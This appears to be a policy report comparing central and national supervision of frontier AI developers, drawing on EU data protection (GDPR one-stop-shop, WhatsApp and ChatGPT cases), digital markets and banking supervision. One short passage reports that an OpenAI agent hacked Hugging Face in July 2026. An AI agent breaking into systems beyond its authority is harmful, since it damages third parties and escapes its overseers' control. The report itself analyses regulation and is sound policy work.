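# Central or national supervision of frontier AI developers: lessons from European data protection, digital markets and banking

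## The choice between central and national supervision

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. There are a handful of them, most are American, and they sell to much of the world. A union or federation that wants to supervise them has to choose between one central body and a separate regulator in each state. Bank regulators have long argued over the same choice, and the European Union has faced it for three groups of firms and decided differently each time.

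Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, one national authority leads on a firm's cross-border cases. The European Commission alone enforces the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which covers the largest online platforms. Under the Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM), the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the euro area's most significant banks through teams of its own staff and national officials. The records of these three systems are the nearest thing to evidence on how governments might divide the oversight of frontier AI developers.

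### Supervision and enforcement

Supervision is continuing oversight of a firm by officials who can demand information and have discretion over what to require. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills traces the practice to banking, where supervisors read internal documents, interview employees, examine new products before launch and ask for changes when something worries them. Enforcement is formal action on a suspected breach, which ends in an order, a fine, commitments from the firm or closure of the case. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Bank Regulation* (2018) makes a similar distinction between the power to monitor and instruct a bank and the power to reprimand one that breaks the rules.

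The AI Office's first formal requests for information show where supervision ends and enforcement begins. The Office, the part of the Commission that oversees providers of general-purpose AI models, sent them to providers on 24 August 2026. Under the definitions above, a request that rests on no suspected breach is supervision, although Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, treats the letters as a sign of active enforcement, as most people would. Enforcement would begin if the answers led the Commission to suspect a breach and open a case. That case could end in a fine of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

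Supervision is hard to study because little of it is public. Outsiders see the cases and have to guess at the rest. Tahyar (2019), a bank lawyer testifying to the US Senate, complained that supervision "happens behind closed doors" and sits uneasily with the rule of law. The three European regimes also do different mixes of work. Banking authorities spend most of their time on supervision, while data protection authorities work largely through cases. That difference, rather than the level of government in charge, may explain some of the gap in their results.

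### One model, many markets

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so the systems that qualify change as models improve. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, covers five of the top developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. All five are American-owned, though Google DeepMind has its head office in London. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and SpaceXAI, which used the least of the five, about 0.6 million. China is the other large producer. In the much wider class of "notable" models, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) counts 59 from the United States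 and 35 from China in 2025. Most countries have no frontier developer, but most have many users, as OpenAI alone serves about a billion people.

A frontier developer can serve a country without having an office there, whereas a bank that takes deposits abroad usually has a local branch that regulators can inspect. Developers usually release the same model in most markets at about the same time, so a flaw that one country's officials miss also reaches users in other countries. Economists call this a spillover, or externality, because some of the harm from weak oversight in one state falls on people in others.

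In July 2026 an OpenAI agent (a model that acts through software tools with little human direction) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By 31 July the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about hacking incidents involving their models (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Its formal powers over model providers took effect two days later. Anything officials in one country had already learned about such agents would have been useful to all the others.

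A model can also cause harm in countries where its developer sells nothing. Some developers release open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, and no regulator can recall the copies. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the best of these, from the developer Z.ai, six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities.

### Four ways to divide the work

Most of the careful thinking about who should supervise comes from banking. *The architecture of supervision* (Ampudia, Beck and colleagues, 2019) reviews the research on local and central supervision of banks. It favours central supervision on the whole, but the ECB, itself a central supervisor, published it, so the studies it cites deserve more weight than its conclusion. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) covers similar questions for AI, but focuses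 more on treaties and international organisations than on the supervision of firms.

The simplest arrangement is for each state to act alone and supervise the firms that operate on its territory. Its main advantage is that a national supervisor knows the local language, law and market. Being close to the firms also seems to help. A study by Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, cited by Ampudia and colleagues, found that when a US federal bank regulator closed some of its local offices, nearby banks took significantly more risk, even though the same agency still supervised them. Cihon and colleagues also point out that a system of separate regulators would break down completely only if all of them failed at once.

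National supervision would duplicate work. Each of the EU's 27 states would need people able to test a frontier model, and such people are scarce everywhere. A state acting alone also has little reason to consider harm to its neighbours. Local knowledge is probably less useful for supervising AI developers than for supervising banks. A Portuguese supervisor knows Portuguese lending well, but has no comparable advantage over other European supervisors in assessing a model built in California. National regulators may still know best how local schools, hospitals and offices use the model.

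Most duplication disappears if the home state, where the firm is established, leads supervision on behalf of the other states. The firm answers to one regulator, which can get to know it well. Banking partly follows this model. A bank's foreign branch generally stays under the supervisor of its home country, while a foreign subsidiary, which is a separate company, comes under the supervisor of the host state, where it does business.

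A home state that leads supervision has a motive to be lenient, because it gets the jobs and tax revenue but shares the harm with other states. Beck, Todorov and Wagner examined interventions in failing banks during the global financial crisis and found evidence that supervisors favoured their own country's shareholders and creditors over foreign ones. Being closer to a firm also seems to make supervisors more lenient. State and federal supervisors take turns rating the soundness of many American banks, on a schedule unrelated to the banks' health. Agarwal and colleagues used this schedule as a natural experiment and found that federal supervisors were twice as likely as state ones to downgrade a bank.

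Letting a firm's home state lead its supervision also encourages regulators to compete for firms, because a company that moves its head office changes its regulator for the whole union. Kisin and Manela, whose work Ampudia and colleagues also review, found that US banks paying higher fees to their supervisor were treated more leniently, plausibly because the supervisor feared losing the fees. Cihon and colleagues accept that "forum shopping", or choosing the friendliest authority, can sometimes do good. The case for it is weaker where one authority's leniency binds all the others.

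A central body acting alone has no home firm to protect and treats harm in every state as its own concern. It can spread the cost of scarce experts over many firms, and it can compare developers and notice when one's safety testing is thinner than its rivals'. But if it misjudges a risk, no other body is responsible for catching the error, and an ineffective body that survives can block a better one. Cihon and colleagues add that lobbyists have only one authority to target, which makes capture (a regulator's drift towards serving the firms, or the state hosting them, instead of the public) cheaper to attempt. They also concede that a fragmented system can favour the richest players, because only they can afford to send people to every forum.

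A subtler objection comes from Colliard's theoretical model, in which a tougher supervisor gives a bank more reason to hide its problems. A move to central supervision can therefore leave the supervisor less well informed, even as it makes supervision tougher. This looks serious for AI, since Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information. Much of what a supervisor would want to know about an unreleased model exists only inside the company.

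The remaining design keeps decisions at the centre and has national staff gather some or all of the facts. This is roughly how the SSM works. A model by Repullo suggests that splitting the two jobs can be best if local officials can collect information more cheaply and central officials find it easier to close a failing bank. The weakness is that national staff may put their own country's interests first. In a model by Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, national staff who expect the centre to use their findings against those interests investigate less thoroughly, and the outcome can be more lenient than if the decision had stayed with the national authority. This result is theoretical, but it suggests checking who hires, appraises and promotes the national members of a joint team.

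The best design depends on the firms and the states. According to Beck and Wagner, a supranational supervisor takes account of cross-border harm that national supervisors ignore, but it imposes a single standard on countries that may want different ones. Central supervision is more likely to be worthwhile when spillovers are large and the countries are alike. A bank's size does not by itself favour either design, because a bigger bank can increase both the benefits and the drawbacks of centralising. Its riskiness does not decide the matter either. In Colliard's model, every supervisor acts against the riskiest banks and none acts against very safe ones, so the choice of supervisor changes the outcome only for banks in between.

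Frontier AI's cross-border spillovers make it look like a strong candidate for central supervision. It is less clear whether the states are alike enough, and they may have political objections even when central supervision makes economic sense. VoxEU's *Supranational supervision* notes that small countries may fear a central body that favours the preferences of large ones, while a country with an international financial centre may object to paying for risks it now passes on to others. A state with a frontier AI developer would have the same reason to object.

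Nearly all of this research also assumes that the firm is based inside the union. Ampudia and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not discuss in detail banks with headquarters outside the euro area, but most frontier AI developers have their headquarters outside the EU. Whichever design the EU picks, its officials will oversee OpenAI and Anthropic as host supervisors, with the firms' staff and computers mostly under another government's law. An American firm's "home state" within the EU, if it has one, is the state where it chose to put its European office.

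### The European institutions

The European Commission is the EU's executive. It proposes laws and, in some fields, especially competition policy, investigates and fines firms itself. Its leaders are politicians, one from each member state. The European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro and has supervised their largest banks since late 2014. EU treaties forbid it from taking instructions from governments. National authorities are the regulators of individual member states, such as Ireland's Data Protection Commission or BaFin, the German financial regulator.

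The choice of supervisor also determines which court first hears a firm's challenge. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, has the last word on what EU law means. A firm that objects to a decision of the Commission or the ECB sues in the General Court, the lower of the two courts there, and can appeal on points of law. A firm that objects to a national authority's decision starts in that country's own courts, which can refer questions of EU law to Luxembourg.

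### Five tests

The three regimes have different aims, so comparing them requires measures that apply to all three. One such measure is consistency, which means that similar firms get similar treatment whichever state they operate from, and that no firm faces contradictory demands. Beck and Wagner show that consistency has a drawback wherever states have good reasons to differ.

A supervisor's resources are its money, staff and technical skill, judged against those of the firms it supervises. In AI, the gap between the two is wide. According to Stan, the EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its powers began. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI.

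Speed is the time from the first sign of trouble to a change in the firm's conduct. The date of a final decision is a poor substitute, because a phone call from a supervisor can change that conduct within a week, while a fine may not change it at all. Independence means freedom from both the firms and the governments that appoint and fund the supervisor, and a supervisor can be free from one but not the other.

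The last test is whether decisions survive in court when firms challenge them. A perfect record is not always a good sign, because an authority that takes only easy cases will rarely lose. This test also conflicts with speed, because officials who expect an appeal spend longer on the case.

Total fines are the figure most often used to compare regulators, but they measure none of the five well. Maximum fines rise with turnover, so one case against a very large company can outweigh hundreds against small ones and make a patchy regime look strict. The total does not show how long the cases took or whether the firms changed their conduct, and courts can reduce or cancel an announced fine on appeal. *Fines for misconduct in the banking sector* explains that bank regulators take enforcement action so that banks correct their deficiencies, but a supervisor who secures a correction early and in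 private adds nothing to the total. A high total may therefore reflect either a determined regulator or one that let many problems develop first.

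## Data protection: one national authority leads for all

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, is the European regime closest to home-state supervision. The national authority that leads on a case must show its proposed decision to the authorities of the other affected states, which can object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the national authorities sit, decides by vote. The EU calls this arrangement the one-stop-shop.

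### From complaint to decision

A case is cross-border if a firm handles personal data through offices in several member states, or if its activities in one state substantially affect people in others. Article 56 of the GDPR gives the lead in such cases to the authority of the state where the firm has its main establishment. The *Annual Report 2025* of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) describes the main establishment as typically the firm's place of central administration in the EU, the place where it takes key decisions about data, or both. A Californian company with its European headquarters in Dublin therefore has the DPC as its lead authority. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, and any national authority can act against it.

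Someone in Lisbon who objects to what a Dublin-based firm does with their data can complain to the Portuguese authority. That authority forwards the complaint to the Irish authority, which leads the case, but remains the complainant's point of contact and has a right to comment on the outcome. The lead authority can also open an investigation on its own initiative. Either way, it gathers the evidence, hears the firm and writes a draft decision that sets out the breaches it found and the fine or order it proposes.

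Under Article 60, the lead authority sends this draft to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. An objection counts only if it is "relevant and reasoned". To be relevant, it must dispute whether the firm broke the law or whether the proposed action complies with the GDPR. To be reasoned, it must give legal and factual arguments and show the risk the draft would pose to people's rights. In *Binding decision 1/2021 on the dispute arisen on the draft decision* (2021), for example, the European Data Protection Board declined to consider the Polish authority's objection to the size of a fine because the authority had offered no argument for a different result. If no authority objects in time, the draft binds them all.

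The lead authority can accept an objection and redraft. If it does not, Article 65 requires it to refer the dispute to the Board. The Board has one month from the day the file is complete to reach a decision by a two-thirds majority, and the chair can add another month for a complex case. If the Board misses that deadline, it has two more weeks to decide by a simple majority. It rules only on the points raised in the objections, and does not investigate or fine firms itself. Its decision binds the national authorities, and the lead authority then has a month to issue a final decision to the firm in its own name.

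Article 66 allows faster action in emergencies. An authority that sees an urgent need to protect people in its own state can impose provisional measures there for up to three months without waiting for the lead authority. If it wants lasting measures, it can ask the Board for an urgent binding decision, which the Board takes by simple majority within two weeks. An authority can also request such a decision when the lead authority has failed to act on an urgent problem.

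Outside emergencies, the other authorities can object only once there is a draft decision. The GDPR sets no deadline for the draft and only requires the lead authority to submit it "without delay".

### Why Ireland leads so often

Apple, Google, Facebook, Microsoft, eBay and Dropbox all have their European bases in Ireland, largely because of its tax rules, according to ITPro's *Irish data regulator fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases*. When the GDPR took effect, having their bases there made Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) their lead regulator for the whole EU. By 2021 the DPC was receiving 21% of the complaints that national authorities passed to one another, although Ireland has about 1% of the EU's population.

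Cross-border complaints have continued to reach Ireland's Data Protection Commission. By the end of 2025 it had received 2,189 and was the lead authority for 1,927 of them. People in other countries had lodged about two-thirds of these with their own authorities, which forwarded them to Dublin.

This concentration lets the Irish authority compare most of the large platforms, much as a central supervisor could. But its delays hold up enforcement across the EU, and other authorities cannot take over its cases just because they have spare staff. Ireland also has a home state's usual motive to be lenient.

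### The WhatsApp case

WhatsApp, the messaging service that Facebook (now Meta) bought in 2014, runs its European business from Dublin. On 10 December 2018, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) opened an inquiry into whether WhatsApp explained clearly enough what it did with people's data, including what it shared with other Facebook companies. The DPC acted after complaints from users and non-users and a request from Germany's federal data protection authority. Non-users were affected because WhatsApp could collect their phone numbers from users' address books.

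An investigator spent nine months establishing the facts and delivered a final report in September 2019. A separate decision-maker then took over, sent WhatsApp preliminary views on the breaches in May 2020 and on penalties in August, and waited for a reply to each. On 24 December 2020, the DPC sent the other authorities the combined draft, which proposed a fine of €30–50 million.

Eight authorities from seven countries objected, and much of the dispute was about the size of the fine. Hungary's authority wanted a fine closer to the legal maximum of 4% of worldwide turnover. Germany's federal authority warned that a fine the firm would hardly notice would not deter other companies. The DPC replied that turnover sets the maximum, while the gravity of the breach and the other factors listed in the GDPR determine how close to it a fine should be. It also refused Italy's request to give more weight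 to an earlier Dutch investigation of WhatsApp, partly because doing so would make the decision riskier to defend in the Irish courts. Other lead authorities would face the same pressure to be cautious because they, unlike the objecting authorities, must defend the final decision in their own courts.

In April 2021 the DPC offered compromises. Italy withdrew one objection, but no single proposal satisfied everyone, and on 3 June the DPC referred the dispute to the Board. The Board decided on 28 July.

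According to the law firm Hunton, the Board held that WhatsApp had also breached the duty to state its legitimate interests in using data, and that its failures together broke the GDPR's general principle of transparency. The Board told the Data Protection Commission (DPC) to use the turnover of the whole Facebook group, and to consider turnover when setting the fine itself as well as its ceiling. It also cut the time WhatsApp had to comply from six months to three. In its *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd*, the DPC attributes the higher fine to the Board's "clear instruction" to reassess and increase it. The final fine, announced on 2 September 2021, was €225 million, at least four and a half times what the DPC had proposed.

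| Stage of the WhatsApp case | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation and drafting in Dublin | 10 December 2018 to 24 December 2020 | 24 months |
| Objections and attempts at compromise | 24 December 2020 to 3 June 2021 | 5 months |
| Dispute before the Board | 3 June to 28 July 2021 | 8 weeks |
| Final decision by the DPC | 28 July to 20 August 2021 | 3 weeks |
| Litigation until the ruling that WhatsApp may sue the Board | 20 August 2021 to 10 February 2026 | 4 years 6 months |

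The DPC's investigation and drafting took about three-quarters of the time up to the final decision. The Board, often described as the cumbersome part of the system, took eight weeks. The court proceedings have lasted longer than the work of all the regulators combined.

WhatsApp contested the fine by challenging the DPC's decision in the Irish courts and asking the EU's General Court to annul the Board's decision. In December 2022 the General Court dismissed the second case without examining its substance, because it considered the Board's decision an intermediate step. In its view, WhatsApp could challenge only the Irish decision, in an Irish court.

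The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed on 10 February 2026, holding in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026) that a firm can challenge such a decision directly. The Board's decision had itself changed WhatsApp's legal position, because the Board had stated its final position on every issue referred to it and the DPC had no discretion to reach a different result. The Court sent the case back to the General Court because the EU courts had not yet ruled on the merits, including whether WhatsApp broke the GDPR, more than seven years after the inquiry opened.

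WhatsApp welcomed the ruling and called the Board an "unelected authority", as The Irish Times' *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026) reports. The company has a fair point about accountability. The Board had dictated part of the outcome, and under the General Court's approach it would not have had to answer for its decision as a defendant. But one fine can now lead to lawsuits in two court systems, and firms can use one to slow the other. Meta asked the Irish High Court to put off its appeal against a different DPC decision until the EU courts in Luxembourg had decided the WhatsApp case. The High Court agreed, but the DPC appealed and the Court of Appeal reversed the delay in May 2025.

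### Unresolved cases and overruled drafts

The best-known figure about the one-stop-shop comes from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group. Its 2021 report, *Europe’s enforcement paralysis*, found that the DPC had failed to resolve 98% of its major cross-border cases. The group counted 164 cases of EU-wide importance on which the DPC was the lead authority in May 2021. The DPC had sent the other authorities draft decisions in four of them in the three years since the GDPR took effect, and the group counted the other 160 as unresolved.

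The count treated any case without a draft as unresolved, so a month-old case counted the same as one from 2018. The DPC's deputy commissioner, Graham Doyle, told ITPro that the figures were inaccurate and that the DPC had resolved over 600 of the more than 1,200 complaints it had received from other authorities. The two sides were counting different things. A regulator can settle hundreds of individual complaints, such as those about a company that was slow to hand over someone's data, without deciding any of the big cases about how a platform makes its money.

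Four draft decisions in three years is a poor record for the DPC, which leads on most of the largest platforms. Spain's authority had produced 41 on a smaller budget. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the DPC, since Spain's authority leads on few of the technology giants and its cases were probably simpler. In July 2021, according to BNN Bloomberg, the DPC had at least 28 privacy investigations open into large technology companies, ten of them into Facebook.

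Counting draft decisions also leaves out supervisory work. In 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) recorded 352 direct supervisory contacts with multinational technology companies, 200 of which it initiated. Such contact can work quickly. In September 2025 the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that an unnamed company was selling precise location data from people's phones. The DPC identified the company and by the end of the year had persuaded it to suspend its processing of location data, but only for Irish users. Authorities in other member states were responsible for the company's affiliates there.

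Other authorities often resisted the Irish drafts that did reach them. A later count by the same campaign group, reported in The Independent's *75% of Irish data watchdog’s GDPR decisions since 2018 overruled*, found that the Board had overruled the DPC in three-quarters of its decisions in EU cases and demanded tougher action. The share rises to 88% without three decisions from January 2023 that were not yet in the Board's register. The Board had done the same to only one other country, in one case. The total must be small if three decisions can move the figure by 13 points, but the pattern is hard to attribute to chance. It was already visible before the WhatsApp case, as Gadgets 360 noted that the DPC had also raised an earlier fine, which ended at just €450,000.

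The Board therefore checked a lead authority that was more lenient than its peers, but it could correct only the draft decisions that reached it.

Viviane Reding, the EU justice commissioner who had been the driving force behind the GDPR, thought the structure itself might be at fault. The Irish Times' *Ireland is a 'GDPR bottleneck' that lets big tech off the hook* describes a September 2021 talk at Dublin City University in which she said she had opposed the one-stop-shop and had wanted a central EU body to handle complaints against large companies. National governments had lobbied for the version that became law. Reding said "everything will be fine" if the national authorities now did their jobs, and that the EU should centralise regulation if they did not. She also credited Luxembourg, whose authority had fined Amazon €746 million that July, with putting pressure on Ireland. This case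 counts against the assumption that home states always compete to be lenient, though a single case is thin evidence that they compete to be strict.

### Fines imposed and fines collected

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) has since imposed more in fines than any other EU data protection authority, with a total of €4.04 billion since May 2018. In February 2026, Business Recorder's *WhatsApp wins court backing to challenge $268 million Irish privacy fine* (2026) put the amount collected at €17.5 million, less than 0.5% of the total. In 2025 the DPC imposed €530.8 million in fines and collected €125,000, all of it from the City of Dublin Education and Training Board, a public body that did not contest its fine in court.

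Irish law explains much of the gap. The DPC cannot collect a fine until a court has confirmed it, and large companies usually appeal first. TikTok is appealing against a €530 million fine and LinkedIn against one of €310 million. In December 2025, more than seven years after the GDPR took effect, the High Court spent three days on preliminary questions in LinkedIn's case, including how closely a judge should review a DPC decision and whether a company may produce new evidence on appeal.

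Appeals can delay changes in companies' conduct as well as the payment of fines. In April 2025 the DPC gave TikTok six months to make its transfers of European users' data to China lawful or suspend them. TikTok told the High Court that complying would mean relocating thousands of staff and spending billions of dollars. In November the court froze the orders until the appeal, on condition that TikTok tell its users more about the transfers and help speed up the appeal. The DPC has challenged the freeze in the Supreme Court.

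Fines still differ widely between countries. In 2025 Germany's authorities issued 499 fines averaging about €96,000 and Spain's issued 324 averaging about €139,000, according to *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary of the Board's figures. Ireland issued four averaging about €133 million, but TikTok's €530 million fine made up almost all of the total. The other three, all against Irish public bodies, came to less than €1 million together. The figures show that the EU's record on large platforms depends on a handful of Irish decisions a year, but not that similar firms get different treatment, because the authorities regulate such different firms.

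### Two years without a dispute

The Board recorded 414 cross-border cases in 2025, up from 350 in 2024, and 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures, up from 982, according to McCann FitzGerald. Of the 2025 procedures, 572 led to final decisions. For the second year running, the Board issued no binding decisions, either to settle disputes under Article 65 or to deal with emergencies under Article 66. The Board takes this as a sign that the national authorities increasingly agree.

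There is good evidence for that reading. The TikTok decision involved a household name, a politically charged subject and a very large fine. Cases like that used to end up before the Board, but this time the other authorities accepted the Irish draft. In a smaller case, about Microsoft's refusal to give a suspended user a copy of their data, another authority objected. The DPC redrafted the decision with that authority, and everyone accepted the new version. Earlier disputes also settled points that no longer need a vote. Since the WhatsApp decision, for example, lead authorities know that they have to base a fine on the turnover of the whole group, and a sensible authority will do so in its first draft.

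However, authorities can only disagree about the drafts they see, and Ireland produced few in 2025 that were worth disputing. The DPC issued seven final decisions under the Article 60 procedure that year. Only the TikTok decision imposed a fine. Two found no breach, and the other four ended in reprimands, one of them with an order to change company policies. Of the 208 cross-border complaints that the DPC closed, 163 (78%) ended instead in an amicable resolution, in which the company satisfies the complainant and the DPC notifies its counterparts. That can be the best result for someone who only wants their data back, but it leaves open whether the company was treating its other users unlawfully.

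Amicable resolution cannot be the whole explanation. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties put the share of complaints settled this way at 83% in 2023, when the Board was regularly overruling Irish drafts, so the DPC was settling complaints at least as often then as it does now. Authorities may also have become less willing to object. A dispute adds months to a case, so an authority that wants a company to change its behaviour soon may accept a fine it considers too low.

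On balance, the absence of disputes seems to reflect real agreement, but over a small number of serious cases. It does not mean that the other authorities have checked the facts. When they received the draft decision on TikTok, the company still maintained that it kept no European users' data on servers in China. It corrected this in April 2025. The decision concerned remote access from China, so its findings did not depend on where the data was stored, and the DPC opened a separate inquiry into the storage in July. But the authorities that approved the draft had relied on the same file and the same statements from the company as the DPC.

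In 2025 the DPC also issued 88 provisional decisions in cross-border cases. The companies can comment on these before the DPC makes a final decision. These cases will be a better test of the Board's explanation, which will look much stronger if they lead to final decisions without disputes.

### Who decides what to investigate

A lead authority can avoid a dispute by narrowing its investigation, because other authorities will find it hard to raise objections about an issue that was never examined. The General Court ruled on this problem in January 2025, after the DPC took the unusual step of suing the Board.

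The case began with complaints from the privacy group noyb against Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The DPC had found that the three services had no legal basis for using ordinary personal data for behavioural advertising. Other authorities objected that it had not looked properly at special categories of data, such as information about health, religion or sexuality, which the GDPR protects more strictly. In December 2022 the Board told the DPC to investigate that question afresh. The DPC argued that the Board could settle disputes about a draft decision but could not order a national authority to investigate something new.

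The court sided with the Board and ordered the Data Protection Commission (DPC) to pay costs, according to the DPC's annual report. An objection can concern the scope of an investigation as well as its conclusions. When it concerns the scope, the Board can order the lead authority to widen its inquiry, investigate further if necessary and submit another draft.

The ruling removes an easy way for a lenient lead authority to protect a firm and moves the system a little closer to central supervision. But the order still depends on the authority that did not want to investigate to carry it out. The Board has no investigators to send to Dublin, and the objection that triggers its order comes only after the first draft is finished, when the evidence may be years old. The dispute over the Board's powers alone took two years.

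### New deadlines from 2027

The EU has tried to fix the timing with Regulation 2025/2518, which sets common procedural rules for cross-border cases. It entered into force on 1 January 2026 and applies from 2 April 2027. Its most important change is a deadline for the stage that took longest in the WhatsApp case. Once its competence is confirmed, a lead authority will have 15 months to send out a draft decision, or up to 27 in exceptionally complex cases. Simple cases, where the main questions have been settled in earlier decisions, can follow a shorter procedure with a 12-month limit, unless another authority objects to using it.

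The Regulation also requires authorities to discuss the scope of an investigation earlier. Within three months of confirming that it is in charge, the lead authority must send the others a summary of the key issues. According to McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*, the summary covers the main facts, the proposed scope of the investigation, the legal questions and, where possible, the likely penalties or orders. The other authorities can comment while the investigation can still be changed. In the WhatsApp case, they first saw the draft two years after the inquiry began, and several of their objections were about what the DPC had left out.

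Smaller provisions deal with friction between national systems. Every authority will have to accept a complaint that contains a standard set of basic information, and the authority that receives it must forward it within six weeks. Authorities will also be able to close a complaint early if the company has fixed the problem and the complainant does not object within four weeks.

The Regulation should therefore help with late disagreements over scope and with mismatched national procedures. Its effect on slow investigations is less certain. The DPC took just over 24 months to produce its WhatsApp draft, which would fit inside the extended limit. Matheson's *GDPR Procedural Regulation* also points out that a decision remains valid if the authority misses the deadline. This sensibly stops companies from escaping fines by dragging out cases, but it leaves little besides embarrassment and pressure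 from other authorities to make an authority meet the deadline. The new rules also add steps. Companies gain a right to see and answer preliminary findings, and complainants gain a right to comment before an authority rejects their case, with three to six weeks for each.

Dale Sunderland, one of Ireland's three data protection commissioners, welcomed the reform overall but told IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, that there was a "question mark" over the time limits. About 45% of the DPC's staff already handle complaints, and Sunderland worried that the new deadlines would pull people away from proactive work. An authority that must finish every complaint on time may open fewer large investigations of its own, which are the cases where the public has most at stake.

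The Regulation does not shorten the litigation. A company will still be able to appeal in its home state's courts, sue the Board in Luxembourg and ask a judge to suspend an order in the meantime. Some companies go to court before the regulator has made a decision. In 2018 a user asked Meta for certain information it held about them, and Meta refused. The DPC sent Meta a preliminary draft decision in October 2025, and Meta challenged the draft in court that December. All 53 cross-border inquiries the DPC had open at the end of 2025, including this one, will continue under the old rules.

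## How data protection authorities handled AI developers

The EU's one-stop-shop was more than four years old when generative AI products reached the public. Some AI developers already had a lead authority. OpenAI had none until February 2024, but the same law applied to it throughout. Comparing these companies is close to a natural experiment on the effect of having a lead authority, although they were not randomly assigned.

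### Italy restricts ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without an office in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) lists among the reasons that ChatGPT gave out inaccurate information about people and had no age check, although OpenAI meant it for users over 13. The authority also doubted that OpenAI had a legal basis for training on personal data.

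The order gave OpenAI 20 days to explain what it had done to comply. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the company blocked access from Italy and offered to cooperate. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met a list of conditions by the end of the month, and told it to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May.

ChatGPT returned to Italy in late April, about four weeks after the order. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), OpenAI had by then added a privacy notice, an age check and a way for people to keep their data out of training. One national authority had got OpenAI to change a product used around the world, and its only real leverage was access to the Italian market.

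The other authorities moved more slowly. Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations in the spring of 2023, and in April the European Data Protection Board set up a task force to coordinate them. The task force could compare findings but not decide cases, and its report of May 2024 offered only "preliminary views". By March 2026 the Garante was still the only authority to have published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch.

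### A fine and a change of regulator

The Garante opened formal proceedings against OpenAI on 26 January 2024. Twenty days later, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) recognised OpenAI Ireland, a subsidiary incorporated the previous March, as the company's EU establishment and so became its lead authority. The Garante sent the DPC its evidence on the violations it considered ongoing and kept responsibility for those it considered finished. On 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million for failing to report the data breach, identify a legal basis for training, inform people properly, check users' ages and run the campaign the Garante had ordered in 2023.

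The Tribunale di Roma (2026), the city's court of first instance, annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. The GDPR has no explicit rule for when a company acquires an EU establishment during a case, so the judge relied on a 2019 opinion of the Board. Under that opinion, a pending case passes to the new lead authority unless another authority has already taken a final decision. The Garante argued that the opinion was about continuing breaches. The judge pointed out that the Board had written only that it "mainly" concerned them, and that limiting it to such breaches would require a court to examine the merits to find out which authority was competent. Other national authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to Dublin.

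Lawyers disagree about whether any authority can still pursue the case. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) predicts that the DPC will take up the alleged breaches, so that the file "merely changes hands". *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), an analysis from the AI-Regulation Chair in Grenoble, argues that there may be no authority able to pursue them, because a lead authority's competence comes from the company's establishment and OpenAI did not yet have one at launch. The firm's reading fits the Board's opinion better, since the Board expected cases to continue after a transfer. But no court has confirmed that Ireland can punish the earlier conduct, and a company facing an Irish fine would certainly argue that it can't.

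The Rome court's reasoning could cause a larger problem with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that has no EU establishment and is under parallel investigation by about a dozen authorities. If DeepSeek opened a recognised office shortly before they reached their decisions, the authorities would lose all of those cases under that reasoning. A developer under investigation therefore has a reason to establish itself quickly and to choose the country carefully. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) notes that OpenAI incorporated its Irish company four days after the data breach. But that was before the Italian order, and the court made no finding about intent. OpenAI was growing fast and had plenty of other reasons to want a European office.

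### Developers under the Irish lead

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has handled AI mostly through supervision. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary arrangement in which companies bring new products to the DPC before launch and the DPC tries to influence their design. The DPC discussed about 180 AI products and services with companies between 2021 and 2025, as Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*.

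The best-known intervention by Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) concerned Meta, which planned to train language models on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. In June 2024, after intensive discussions with the DPC, Meta agreed to pause before the training started. When it went ahead nearly a year later, in May 2025, it gave users clearer notices and an easier way to object, removed identifying details from the data and filtered the models' output.

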